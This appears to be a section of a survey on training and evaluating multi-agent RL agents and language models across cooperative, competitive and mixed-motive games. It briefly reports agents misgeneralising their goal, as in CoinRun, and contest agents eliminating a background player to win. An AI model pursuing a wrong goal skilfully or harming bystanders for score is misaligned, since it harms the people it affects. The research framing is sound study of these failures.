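If the reference chooses all actions equally often, the penalty is equivalent to an entropy bonus, which rewards the agent for acting randomly. The rule then becomes the quantal response rule with β = 1/ρ. In *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search*, Jacob, Wu and colleagues (2021) note that agents using this uniform reference move towards a quantal response equilibrium. They generalise this method by using a reference learned from people.

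This kind of penalty does not correct the objective. Suppose a selfish agent plays the public goods game at f = 1.5, where contributing costs it 1 coin, and the reference contributes 90% of the time. With ρ = 1, the agent contributes 77% of the time. An observer who assumed an ordinary quantal response with β = 1 would infer a weight on others of about 0.73, although the true weight is zero. If the stakes rise tenfold, contributing costs 10 coins and the agent contributes only 0.04% of the time.

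A reference policy can protect an agent's ability to work with partners who share its conventions. The best evidence comes from Diplomacy, in which seven players compete for 34 supply centres. Only one can win, but winning almost always requires help from others. In the "no-press" version, players cannot talk, so they must signal their intentions through their moves. DORA, trained only against copies of itself, reached a superhuman level in a two-player version, where interests are strictly opposed, but in the seven-player game it played poorly with any agents other than its own copies.

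Jacob and colleagues used a policy trained to imitate human games as the reference and applied the penalty while the agent planned its moves. With ρ = 0.1, the agent predicted people's moves about as well as the imitation policy did and scored 1.4 times as much. With ρ = 0.001, it scored slightly higher and predicted moves slightly better than unpenalised planning did.

Similar methods also showed benefits in chess and Go, which are competitive, and in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. The evidence covers all three interaction types, but each game had its own human reference, and no agent was transferred from one type to another.

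In *Mastering the Game of No-Press Diplomacy via Human-Regularized Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, Bakhtin, Wu and colleagues (2022) extended the penalty to training. Their agent, Diplodocus, plans as if the players differ in how closely they follow human play, but uses a small ρ for its own moves. They tested two versions, one trained with a stronger penalty than the other, against other agents and in a 200-game tournament with 62 people. Each tournament game had one agent and six people, so equally strong players would each average a score of 14.3%.

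| Agent | Use of human play | Score among agents | Score among people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diplodocus-High | Stronger penalty | 28% | 27% |
| Diplodocus-Low | Weaker penalty | 29% | 26% |
| BRBot | Trained to beat an imitation of people | 18% | 23% |
| DNVI | Starting point only | 15% | – |
| DORA | None | 13% | 13% |

The standard errors are 1 point among agents and 3 to 4 among people, so the tournament alone does not show that Diplodocus is better than BRBot. DNVI's result suggests that starting from human play is not enough. Without a continuing penalty, its play drifted away from people's during training. Three expert players also judged the tournament games without knowing which agent was which, and each named a version of Diplodocus as the agent they would most like to cooperate with.

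Diplodocus is still rewarded only for its own score. The penalty makes its play more familiar to the people it plays with, but the reference policy will be out of date if they adopt new conventions.

### When the weight on others really changes

The invariance penalty assumes that all demonstrators share one true goal, which is false if a colleague has become a rival. In the two-feature example, suppose the agent's weight on its partner is 1 in the cooperative setting and −1 in the competitive one. Its reward is x₁ + x₂ in the first setting, where x₂ = x₁, and x₁ − x₂ in the second, where x₂ = −x₁, so it equals 2x₁ in both.

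Fixed weights of (2, 0) therefore fit all the data perfectly. A method that fits one reward to both settings would infer a selfish agent with strong preferences and miss both of its attitudes. The error would appear in a mixed-motive game. At f = 1.5, contributing costs the agent 1 coin and gives its partner 3, so the inferred reward for contributing is −2. If the agent still regards its partner as a colleague, the true reward is −1 + 3 = 2.

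The designer should hold only the intrinsic part of the reward fixed and estimate the weight the agent puts on others separately in each setting. Data from these settings alone can't separate the weights from the intrinsic part, so the designer also needs to observe choices that affect only the agent itself. Training agents with randomly drawn social preferences is one way to produce more varied data.

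Villin and Dimitrakakis's model already shares intrinsic rewards across groups, but also keeps each agent's λ fixed. None of the regularisers above penalises only the intrinsic part of the reward.

The table includes AIRL's restriction to state-only rewards. The evidence for reward and component regularisers comes from single-agent settings, while the evidence for a human reference includes games with up to seven players.

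| Regulariser | What it holds fixed | Change it may help with | How its failure shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on large weights | The size of the weights | Noise in scarce data | The reward vanishes or reverses when features that moved together separate |
| State-only reward | No direct reward for actions | New dynamics | The agent ignores real costs of acting |
| Information bottleneck | How much of the state can affect the reward | A new layout | The reward ignores a detail that was rare in training |
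| Invariance penalty | One reward for all groups | New dynamics, unevenly sampled behaviour | A changed attitude looks like a stronger or weaker preference |
| Independently obtainable components | Separate behaviour for each component | Rewards limited to part of the environment | A component is zero everywhere, or aligned interests merge |
| RD2 | Small, distinct masks | None tested | Part of a reward appears in the wrong component |
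| Entropy bonus | Some randomness in behaviour | Small errors in estimated rewards | The agent often makes costly mistakes |
| Reference-policy penalty | Behaviour close to the reference | New partners with the same conventions | Cooperation disappears when the stakes rise |

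## Training across a range of interaction types

In the public goods game at f = 3.5, an agent that pursues only its own coins behaves like one that pursues the pair's total. If the designer rewards the pair's total, adding games at f = 1.5 makes the selfish agent lose reward, so training can correct it. Varied incentives help rule out wrong objectives if they include cases where the objectives lead to different behavior and the agents can tell those cases from the others.

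### Random teams and random weights

Baker (2020), in *Emergent Reciprocity and Team Formation from Randomized Uncertain Social Preferences*, varies how much each agent's training reward depends on the other agents' rewards. The method, called RUSP, leaves the game's rules and payoffs unchanged. Each training episode starts with three random draws.

1. Split the agents into teams. Every set of team sizes is equally likely, including teams of one. Five agents have seven possible sets, from a single team of five to five loners.
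2. For each agent, draw a number between 0 and 1 for itself and for each teammate, then divide these numbers by their sum. An agent that draws 0.6 for itself and 0.2 for its only teammate gets weights of 0.75 and 0.25. These weights form one row of a reward-sharing matrix T, and agent i trains on Tᵢ₁r₁ + … + Tᵢₙrₙ.
3. Show each agent its own noisy copy of T. The noise level of every entry is random, up to a limit σ_max, and differs between agents. An agent sees how noisy each entry is but not its true value.

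After training, Baker tests the agents in the original game. Each agent then has a weight of 1 on its own reward and 0 on everyone else's, and sees these weights without noise.

In Baker's prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each and two defectors get 0 each. A lone defector gets 4 and its partner gets −2. Let w be an agent's weight on its own payoff and 1 − w its weight on its partner's. The agent's reward is then:

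| | Agent cooperates | Agent defects |
|---|---|---|
| Partner cooperates | 2 | 4w − 2(1 − w) = 6w − 2 |
| Partner defects | −2w + 4(1 − w) = 4 − 6w | 0 |

Cooperating is better in both rows when w is below 2/3. In a single round, an agent with a weight of 0.6 on itself should therefore cooperate whatever its partner does, while an agent with a weight of 0.75 should defect.

Half of all two-player episodes have no team, so both agents have w = 1. In the other half, an agent's w exceeds 2/3 when its draw for itself is more than twice its draw for its teammate, which happens a quarter of the time. If the draws are independent, cooperating is the better single-round action for both agents in about 28% of episodes, for only one in 19% and for neither in 53%. The same payoff table therefore produces games of common interest, the original dilemma and games where cooperating is better for only one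 agent. It never produces a strictly competitive game, because both agents prefer payoffs of 2 each to 0 each at any of these weights.

### When reciprocity appeared

Baker's agents played the prisoner's dilemma for ten rounds on average and could see each other's last action. Agents trained only on their own payoffs ended up always defecting. Agents trained with randomized uncertain social preferences (RUSP) cooperated with copies of themselves, and defected more often against a partner that always defects than against one that always cooperates. They reciprocated even though their reward in the test did not include their partner's payoff.

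A selfish agent can benefit from reciprocity. With a partner who stops cooperating after the first defection, steady cooperation earns 2 points a round, or an average of 20 per game, while defecting immediately earns 4 points and then nothing. But selfish learners that have all come to defect never meet such a partner. Baker hypothesizes that an agent unsure whether its partner is a friend has to watch what the partner does, and so becomes a partner worth cooperating with.

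Two of Baker's variations on the noise support this explanation.

| Noise in the agents' copies of T | Behaviour in the test |
|---|---|
| Separate noise, separate noise levels | Cooperation and reciprocity |
| Separate noise, same noise levels | Cooperation, often even with a constant defector |
| Same noise, same noise levels | Constant defection |

When both agents see the same noisy matrix, they have the same information about the relationship, so neither can learn anything more about it from the other's actions.

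Equal sharing without noise also failed to produce reciprocity. Each agent then has w = 1/2 with a teammate and w = 1 otherwise, and can tell from the matrix which value applies. It can therefore learn to cooperate with teammates and defect against others without using its partner's record. Baker counted a policy as reciprocal if, over ten rounds, it defected at least one more time against the constant defector than against the constant cooperator. These agents never met even that standard.

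Agents had more difficulty keeping track of reputations. In a three-agent version, two random agents played each round while the third watched. RUSP agents usually treated a stranger as it deserved, based on its past play with others. Selfish agents and RUSP agents without noise did not learn to do this. In a second test, an agent met a cooperative partner, watched that partner play a constant defector, and then played each of them. In some runs, it cooperated up to 60% more often with the cooperative partner than with the defector, but it was far from perfect. Even this partial success required frequent practice against earlier versions of the policy.

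Noise made little difference in the grid worlds Harvest and Cleanup. RUSP agents reached total rewards comparable to those of earlier methods even when they could see the random weights exactly. This fits the other results if noise mainly teaches agents to react to their partners, since the experiments in these two games measured the group's total reward and not how agents treated a defector.

In Oasis, a physics simulation with three agents and enough food for two, RUSP agents formed coalitions. A single agent suffered up to 90% of the deaths in an episode, but the average reward was higher than among selfish agents. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much the designer cares about the excluded agent. Training also took many episodes, about 3.8 million for 1,000 iterations, and agents with fixed teams of two and one still controlled the food more reliably.

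The test game isn't new to RUSP agents, because their training includes episodes in which no agent shares reward, although usually with some noise. The results therefore show better play within the training range, not transfer to an unseen type of interaction.

### Noise about the payoffs

Orzan and colleagues found that uncertainty reduced cooperation. They trained a pool of ten agents on public goods games with f drawn evenly from 0.5 to 3.5, and had two agents at a time play 200 rounds. Each agent's reward was its own coins. In the noisy version, each agent saw f with an error with standard deviation 2, which is large for a range of 3.

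They also tried a self-play bonus, equal to what an agent would earn against a copy of itself if its latest reading of f were correct. The bonus made up 90% of the reward and the real payoff 10%. Against a copy, contributing earns 4f and keeping earns 4, so the bonus favours contributing whenever the reading is above 1.

The table shows how often agents contributed in the experiments. The last column, calculated for comparison, shows how often a selfish agent would contribute if it made the best choice for itself based on each noisy reading alone. Since f is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 3.5, that agent should contribute whenever the reading is above 2.

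| | No noise | Noise | Noise and bonus | Best selfish rule with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f = 0.5 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.31 | 0.23 |
| f = 1.5 | 0.78 | 0.16 | 0.45 | 0.40 |
| f = 3.5 | 0.98 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.77 |
| Mean distance from the best action for the pair | 0.08 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.35 |
| Mean loss to the pair per decision, in coins | 0.2 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

The pair does best by keeping at f = 0.5 and contributing at f = 1.5 and 3.5. With noise, for example, the distances are 0.09, 0.84 and 0.60, which average 0.51. A wrong action costs the pair 2 coins at f = 0.5 or 1.5, and 10 coins at f = 3.5.

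At f = 3.5, contributions fell from 98% to 40%. Noise alone would have brought a well-trained selfish agent down only to 77%, so most of the fall came from the agents' failure to learn. The bonus raised contributions to roughly the level that well-trained selfish agents should have reached without it. But when the true f is 0.5, the reading is above 1 about 40% of the time, and the bonus then rewards a contribution that destroys coins.

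The fall at f = 1.5 is different, because an agent that trains on its own coins should keep them there. The 78% without noise was therefore an error that happened to help the pair, and a simpler, table-based learner didn't make it. Orzan and colleagues suggest two possible causes: the neural-network method doesn't guarantee an equilibrium, and contributing earns more across half the range of f, so agents may have carried habits from those games into the dilemma.

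### What the agents are unsure about

Baker's agents are unsure about their relationship with a partner, but they have a memory and can see past actions, so the partner's behaviour gives them evidence about it. In the basic experiments of Orzan and colleagues, agents are uncertain about f and see only a reading of it. They have no memory and no record of their partner, so they cannot resolve this uncertainty. Baker also removes the noise before testing, while Orzan and colleagues leave it in.

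A partner's actions could have been useful in the public goods game as well. If both agents followed the best selfish rule, a partner would contribute 77% of the time at f = 3.5 and 23% at f = 0.5. Seeing one contribution would multiply the odds of the higher value over the lower one by 3.4, and seeing two, each based on a fresh reading, would multiply them by nearly 12. An agent could also average its own readings over the 200 rounds, which would cancel most of the noise. Neither paper includes such a test, so it is a guess that memory would turn the harm into a benefit.

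Orzan and colleagues test reputation as a source of information about partners. Each agent's reputation is either good or bad. When f is at least 1, an agent earns a good reputation by contributing when its partner's reputation is good and not contributing when it is bad. Showing agents their partner's reputation raised contributions under noise from 40% to 65% at f = 3.5 and from 16% to 33% at f = 1.5.

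The results improved further when half the population were fixed agents that followed this norm and the learners also received the self-play bonus. Contribution rates were then 15%, 71% and 91% at the three values of f, for a mean distance of 0.18. This setup requires a designer who can control half the population.

### Randomising the payoffs

*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2021) randomises the payoffs to help learners find cooperative solutions they would otherwise miss. In one of its stag hunts, two hunters get 4 each for sharing a stag and 1 each if both hunt hares. If only one hunts the stag, that hunter gets −10 and the hare hunter gets 3. Tang and colleagues prove that basic gradient learning from a random start leads both players to hunt the stag at most 16% of the time. If the lone stag hunter gets −50 instead,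 the limit is 4%.

Their remedy is to draw all four payoffs at random, train a new pair of policies on each draw, and test each pair in the original game. After ten draws, the chance that no pair has learned to share the stag is below 1%. The best pair can then train further on the original payoffs. In a ten-round hunt with the −50 penalty, two hunters trained directly on the original payoffs earned 20 points together. Hunters trained with a reward only for sharing the stag earned about 75 of a possible 80 points together in the original game.

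This procedure trains a separate policy for every reward. Tang and colleagues also tried training a single policy that took the reward weights as input. They used a simplified version of Agar.io, an online game where players grow by eating smaller cells. Training was unstable, and the policy behaved almost the same way whatever the weights were. They think the algorithm concentrated on the weights that made reward easy to earn.

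That result matters for making λ an input that an operator can change later. RUSP also trains one policy with the weights as an input, but Baker's tests all set the weight on others to zero, so they show that the policy plays the selfish game well but don't show whether changing the weights would change its behaviour.

The separate policies can also serve as training partners. Tang and colleagues trained an agent with a mixture of cooperative and competitive players in Agar.io, without any label for which type it faced, then switched the other player halfway through a test game.

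| Reward after the switch | Adaptive agent | Cooperative specialist | Competitive specialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opponent becomes cooperative | 2.5 | 3.6 | 1.1 |
| Opponent becomes competitive | 0.7 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

The adaptive agent avoided the worst result in both directions. The exact gaps are uncertain because there were only three runs, with standard deviations of 0.5 to 1.2. The agent's reward function never changed, so it learned only to recognise an opponent, not when its regard for others should change.

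### Incentives that keep pace with changing rewards

Peer incentivisation methods let agents reward or penalise one another during training. *Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan and colleagues, 2026) shows that a fixed incentive can stop working when the scale of the rewards changes. In an earlier scheme, MATE, cooperators exchange tokens of a fixed value. With Baker's payoffs, the token must be worth at least 2 to make cooperation safe when another agent defects. Tripling every payoff raises the threshold to 6, so a token of 2 is then too small, although the dilemma is the same.

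Altmann and colleagues point out that rescaling the returns doesn't fix the ratio between the incentive and the payoff. Their scheme, DRIVE, bases the incentive on the rewards.

1. An agent whose latest step went at least as well as its critic had predicted sends its reward to its neighbours.
2. Each neighbour replies with its own average reward minus the number it received.
3. The sender adds the lowest reply to its reward, and a neighbour subtracts from its own reward the lowest reply it has given.

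Suppose one agent keeps exploiting another in Baker's dilemma. The defector sends 4, and the victim, whose average is −2, replies with −6. The defector's reward becomes 4 − 6 = −2 and the victim's becomes −2 + 6 = 4. This swaps the two payoffs, so each agent does better by cooperating whatever the other does. Tripling the payoffs also triples the reply.

Altmann and colleagues tested four schedules for changing rewards during training. One raised the rewards fivefold, another shrank them to about 2% of their original size, a third multiplied them by 10 and then by slightly more in steps, and the last made them swing up and down. They used a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a coin-collecting game with two or four agents and a harvesting game with twelve. The first three schedules had no significant effect on DRIVE, while the fourth caused brief dips when the rewards came close to zero. MATE lost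 cooperation in every case except the harvesting game with steadily rising rewards, and sometimes did worse than agents without incentives.

All of these changes keep the game a prisoner's dilemma. In another type of game, the same mechanism could do harm by preserving cooperation even when it is wasteful. At f = 0.5 in the public goods game, a lone keeper ends with 5 coins and its partner with 1. If the agents exchange payoffs, an agent whose partner contributes gets 2 coins for contributing and 1 for keeping, while an agent whose partner keeps gets 5 for contributing and 4 for keeping. Both agents would therefore contribute and end with 2 coins each, when they could have kept 4 each.

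DRIVE also relies on honest messages. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that a false reply can impose an undeserved penalty, and a rival would have an incentive to send one.

### Language models trained on several games

In *MARSHAL*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B, a small open language model, through self-play on three games. Tic-tac-toe and Kuhn poker, a very small version of poker, are competitive. Mini Hanabi is a cooperative card game in which the players share the score. They trained a specialist on each game and a generalist on all three, then tested these models on harder, related games.

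The generalist improved by 28.7% on Leduc hold'em, a larger poker game, and by 22.9% on a harder version of Hanabi. Some skills also seemed to transfer between types of game. The tic-tac-toe specialist got steadily better at Mini Hanabi as it trained, although it had never played a cooperative game. Yuan and colleagues suggest that it learned general skills such as planning over several turns.

They then used the models in systems where several copies of a model work on the same maths or science question. In a debate system, average accuracy over seven benchmarks was 72.5% for the original model and 75.0% for the tic-tac-toe specialist. A model from *SPIRAL* (2025), which trains only on zero-sum games, reached 73.4%. The models trained on competitive games did well in the debate system, the Hanabi specialist in a collaborative system, and the generalist in both. This pattern suggests that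 matching training to use may help, but both systems are scored on the final answer, so the debaters' payoffs are not truly opposed.

These results are about skill. A model can get better at Hanabi after training on tic-tac-toe because it tracks the state of a game more carefully, without any change in how it would treat a partner whose interests conflict with its own. Yuan and colleagues also did not train on mixed-motive games, the third category in evaluation suites such as *VS-Bench* (2025).

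Language models also have existing tendencies in such games. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that models cooperate surprisingly often in the prisoner's dilemma but do much worse in a game where two players who want to meet prefer different places. Many of the models behind these findings, such as Llama 3 and GPT-4, are now old, but a designer should still measure how a model plays each type of game before training. Otherwise, behavior the model already had may be mistaken for an effect of the training.

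### Choosing the mix and noticing when it is unbalanced

Sampling a parameter uniformly can produce an unequal mix of interaction types. If f is drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 3.5, one sixth of the games fall below 1, a third are dilemmas, and in half contributing is each player's best action. A designer can instead choose the type first and then draw a value from that type's range. Extra draws around the points where the best action changes (f = 1 and f = 2 here, or w = 2/3 in Baker's dilemma) give the agent practice at distinguishing neighbouring cases.

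Designers also need to check random weights against each game in the mix. In a two-player zero-sum game, an agent that puts weight w on its own payoff and 1 − w on its opponent's receives (2w − 1) times its own payoff, so it does best by losing whenever w is below 1/2. In two-player games, RUSP gives such a weight to half of all agents that have a teammate. To prepare agents for rivals, the designer needs negative weights on others' payoffs. Baker reports, without details, that reputation emerged much more stably in later experiments with negative weights.

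When the mix contains different games, their scores need a common range, or the game with the largest scores will dominate the updates. Yuan and colleagues doubled the tic-tac-toe reward so the gap between the worst and best result was 4 points in all three games. They also compared each result with the average for the same role, since moving first is an advantage in tic-tac-toe.

An average over interaction types can hide an imbalance between them. In the noisy public goods game, the self-play bonus reduced the mean distance from 0.51 to 0.36, but wasteful contributions at f = 0.5 rose from 9% to 31%. Plotting behaviour against f would show this, as well as habits spreading from the most common type to the others, which probably explains the 78% contribution rate at f = 1.5.

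Two more checks are easy to run. The first holds the game fixed and varies the weight given to the policy as input. If the policy's behaviour hardly changes, as in Agar.io, it has learned the same compromise for every weight. The second pairs the agent with a partner that always cooperates and then with one that always defects. An agent that treats them alike probably either trained with partners that were too similar or could not observe its partners' actions.

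## Testing whether the objective holds in a new interaction type

An agent that earns little reward in a new setting may have lost its skill, or it may be skilfully pursuing the wrong goal. More practice helps in the first case, but in the second, better skills can make the agent do more damage.

### Lost skill and wrong goals

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) shows that an agent can keep its skills in a new setting but pursue the wrong objective. The researchers trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin worth 10 points. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end, generally ignoring the coin. An agent that had lost its skills would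 have died or got stuck on the way.

The training levels had many different layouts, but this variety didn't help because the coin was always in the same place. Placing it at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In another test, an agent that had learned to reach a yellow line had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Its training reward was correct, but it was consistent with both a preference for yellow objects and a preference for lines.

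These are single-agent games, but the same ambiguity can arise between agents. Suppose a designer wants a warehouse robot to help robots that share its reward, but trains it only with teammates. The robot may instead learn to help whoever is near, since both rules lead to the same actions in training. When it later works beside a rival company's robot, it has lost its skill if it drops its parcels, but has probably learned the wrong rule if it delivers them neatly to the rival's shelf.

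A single choice between contributing and keeping coins can't show this difference, because neither action takes any skill. The designer also needs a task that the agent can do well or badly, or questions that check whether it understands the game. A 2025 benchmark described in *Agentic Large Language Models* has language models play purely cooperative games and answer questions about them. The best model scored below 40% on joint planning. That result is old, but a model that is weak at joint planning could fail to help a partner only because it can't work out how.

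### Changing one thing at a time

Moving an agent from a team game to a contest usually changes the payoffs, the partners and the game's appearance all at once. If the agent fails, the designer can't tell which change caused the failure.

The public goods game with 4 coins each can separate them. Suppose an agent trains at f = 1.5 with teammates who always wear blue badges. The designer wants it to maximise the pair's coins when its partner is a teammate, and its own coins otherwise. The agent contributes in training, as it should. The designer then makes three changes, undoing each before making the next.

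1. Lower f to 0.5, with the same teammate and badge.
2. Replace the teammate with a stranger who doesn't share the agent's reward but wears a blue badge.
3. Give the teammate a red badge.

| Setting | Correct objective | Fixed cooperative habit | Learned cue (blue badge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | contributes | contributes | contributes |
| New payoffs | keeps | contributes | contributes |
| New partner | keeps | contributes | contributes |
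| New badge | contributes | contributes | keeps |

An agent that values everyone's coins equally would pass two of these tests, because it keeps its coins at f = 0.5 and contributes when the teammate wears red. Only the test with the stranger reveals the mistake. This agent resembles the robot that helps whoever is near.

The tests are fair only if the agent can find out who shares its reward. If the badge was the only sign of a teammate in training, it was reasonable for the agent to rely on it. In Baker's training method, each agent sees its reward-sharing weights. A designer could provide the same information here, so that the agent wouldn't need the badge to identify its teammates.

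Agents' choices are also noisy, so the designer needs about 200 episodes in each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in contributions from 90% to 80%. The designer also needs several training runs, because two runs of the same algorithm can learn different rules. Some failures appear only when two things change together. An agent might follow the badge only when the stakes are high. Three changes, each present or absent, give eight combinations, so the designer can test them all.

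### Unfamiliar partners in Melting Pot

Melting Pot is a suite of simulated worlds for testing agents with new partners while the rules and payoffs stay the same. *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot* (Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues, 2021) describes the first version, which has 21 worlds, called substrates, for two to sixteen players. Some are purely competitive, some have a common goal and many are mixed.

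Researchers can train agents in a substrate for as long as they like. They then test the agents, without further learning, in about 85 scenarios with background players the agents have never met. The trained agents are the majority in resident mode and the minority in visitor mode. A third mode fills every place with copies of one agent, which exposes specialists that rely on others to do the remaining work. The main score is the trained agents' average reward, usually scaled so that random play scores 0 and an agent trained directly on the test scenario scores 1.

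Leibo and colleagues tried three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and a "prosocial" version that maximised the group's average reward. The prosocial agents did worse overall. In Stag Hunt, and in a game where two players want to meet but prefer different places, two of the prosocial versions matched their selfish counterparts in training but scored closer to random in the tests. They had learned only to cooperate, so defectors could exploit them.

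Part of this gap may arise because the score leaves out the background players' rewards. In the public goods game at f = 1.5, an agent that maximises the pair's coins contributes even when its partner doesn't, which leaves it with only 3 coins. It would get a poor score despite following its objective. Background players earned more on average with prosocial agents than with selfish ones.

The results also varied by game. In Clean Up, the river-cleaning game, only prosocial agents did significantly better than random.

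*Melting Pot 2.0* (Agapiou, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2022) expanded the suite to more than 50 substrates and 250 scenarios. Selfish agents again did better overall, but prosocial agents were now best in several substrates, including Stag Hunt, where two prosocial agents had done badly the year before. The new version had different scenarios and retuned agents, so the earlier Stag Hunt result may be due more to that setup than to prosocial rewards.

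Scaled scores can also be misleading. In Coins, agents that defect usually score around zero, agents that cooperate score well above it, and random play scores far below it. Suppose random play scores −100 and the agent used as the upper limit scores 10. Two defectors scoring 0 would then each have a scaled score of 0.91. Agapiou and colleagues found that none of their agents had learned to cooperate in Coins, although the scaled scores looked strong.

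Each Melting Pot substrate has its own observations and actions, so researchers train separate agents for each. Melting Pot can show that a training method works in both competitive and cooperative games, but it never tests the same trained agent in both. That test requires a game whose payoffs can change while everything else stays familiar to the agent, such as the public goods game.

### What contests reward

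*Melting Pot Contest* (Trivedi, Khan and colleagues, 2024) describes a 2023 competition on four of the mixed-motive substrates. The final evaluation compared 23 teams on 51 scenarios they hadn't seen, and eight beat the best existing baseline. The winner used hand-written rules, with a separate policy for each substrate and a way to tell its own agents from strangers. The top two teams did very well in a few substrates and very badly in others.

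Background players often earned little when they played with high-scoring teams. In one recorded game, two agents from the same team eliminated the only background player and then shared the territory. The contest's score rewarded them for cooperating with each other. Trivedi and colleagues concluded that they should have ranked teams by substrate and used several measures of welfare.

The following year's contest used language models in text-based scenarios. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai et al., 2025) reports the results. Twenty-five teams wrote code around the same small model, Gemma 2 9B, for example to give it memory or help it calculate. The agents haggled over fruit, chose a pub with friends, decided whether to strike, negotiated an alliance between villages and played short games on a reality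 show.

The final used 14 new scenarios. Agents averaged 0.426 on a scale from 0 (the lowest possible score) to 1 (the highest), and only five did significantly better than a baseline called the "rational agent". Scenarios that required persuasion, negotiation or following conventions lowered expected scores by 10 to 20 percentage points.

Several participants said their agents did much better on the practice scenarios than on the new ones. This suggests overfitting, but the new scenarios could change the time, place, number of players and partners, so it's hard to say what the agents had relied on. Gemma 2 also sometimes failed to produce meaningful text, which is a loss of skill rather than a wrong goal. The contest is weak evidence about competition, because most scenarios offered something to gain by cooperating. A score from a small 2024 model also doesn't show what current models can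 do.

### Scoring the worse of two cases

Pedersen and Crandall (2026), in *REGAETuning out of Rabbit Holes in Mixed-Motive, Contextual Bandit Problems*, use a score that an agent can't raise by doing well with only one kind of partner. They test each agent with uncooperative partners and with cooperative ones, and calculate

competitive score = (reward earned − lowest possible) / (highest possible − lowest possible)

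cooperative score = (reward earned − reward it can guarantee itself) / (reward if all cooperate − reward it can guarantee itself)

The adaptability score is the smaller of the two.

In their prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 3 each and two defectors get −1 each. A lone defector gets 5 and its partner −3. The uncooperative partner always defects. The cooperative partners are a copy of the agent and a tit-for-tat player, which cooperates first and then repeats its partner's last move. Over 30 rounds, three simple strategies would score as follows.

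| Strategy | Competitive | Cooperative | Average | Adaptability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Always defect | 1 | 0.03 | 0.51 | 0.03 |
| Tit-for-tat | 0.97 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.97 |

Pedersen and Crandall trained agents to choose among ready-made strategies in this game, a stag hunt for three hunters, and a ten-player game about popularity. Adaptability averaged 0.188 with a standard training method, which mixes a little random exploration into the agent's usual choices. It rose to 0.418 when agents first explored entirely at random, learned from the results, and then acted on what they had learned.

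The stag hunt shows why each model's scores should be combined before averaging across models. Of 90 models trained with the standard method, 41 always hunted the hare and 49 always hunted the stag, whatever their partners did. One group of 30 averaged 0.474 on the competitive score and 0.575 on the cooperative score, which looks like moderate ability at both. But when Pedersen and Crandall took the smaller of each model's two scores and then averaged, the result was 0.099.

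Adaptability measures only the agent's own reward. A selfish agent that has learned tit-for-tat gets a nearly perfect score, and the cooperative score can exceed 1 if an agent exploits partners who are trying to cooperate. A designer who cares about the partners also needs to report their rewards.

### Language models in different types of game

*Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, April 2026 preprint) is the widest comparison of language models here. It tested 25 models from seven developers on 38 games, including auctions, coordination games, bargaining and social dilemmas. The models were fairly similar in coordination, with scores from 0.62 to 0.85, but their cooperation rates ranged from 1.5% to 71.5%. A model's play in an auction or a coordination game therefore poorly predicts its behavior in a social dilemma.

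| Model | Cooperation overall | After partner cooperated | After partner defected | Final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 71.5% | 92.8% | 4.5% | 56.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 56.2% | 77.5% | 2.8% | 0% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.0% | below 2.7% |

Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro end games differently, which their overall rates don't show. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in more than half of cases up to the ninth round, then always defected in the tenth, when its partner could no longer respond. Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperated to the end. This may reflect some regard for its partner, but Affonso acknowledges that the model may just not reason backwards from the last round. A final round in which cooperating harmed both players would help distinguish regard for the partner from a habit of returning cooperation.

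The overall cooperation rates are only roughly comparable between models. The nine larger models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Pro, played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination. The 16 smaller ones, including GPT-5 Nano, also played against one another. A model that reciprocates will cooperate more if its opponents do. But differences in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's low rate, since it almost always defected even after its partner had cooperated. The figures cover only models available by April 2026.

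A model's prompt can change the results too. In *Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), people and language models made private deals while each raced to be the first to reach a secret objective. The people were significantly less reliable partners than the models. When the researchers revised the models' prompts based on differences between how people and models negotiated, the models' win rate rose from 22.2% to 32.7%. A test result therefore applies to a particular combination of model and prompt, and a designer should repeat the test after changing either.

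*M3-BENCH* (2026) examines an agent's actions, stated reasons and messages across 24 mixed-motive tasks, rather than only its final choice. This could help distinguish a model that cooperates to build a reputation from one that gives fairness as its reason, although a stated reason may not be what produced the action.

### What a good score can hide

An agent that scores 0.9 in cooperative games, 0.9 in mixed-motive ones and 0 in competitive ones averages 0.6, the same as an agent that scores 0.6 in all three. The designer should report the score for each type separately and, within each type, look at the group of partners with which the agent scores lowest.

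Cooperation rates count wasteful cooperation as success. An agent that always contributes has a perfect rate even at f = 0.5, where contributing is wasteful. The self-play bonus of Orzan and colleagues encouraged contributions at that value, and a cooperation rate would count them in the bonus's favour. It's safer to measure how much an action loses compared with the best action under the intended objective, because this penalises both wasteful contributions and missed opportunities.

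Language models may also recognise a game they have read about. Affonso replaced "cooperate" and "defect" with randomly chosen letters, which prevents a model from reacting to the words. But the example prompt still used the textbook prisoner's dilemma payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 1, and Affonso did not test different cover stories at scale. So a model could still recall the usual advice for that game without working out the consequences of its choice.

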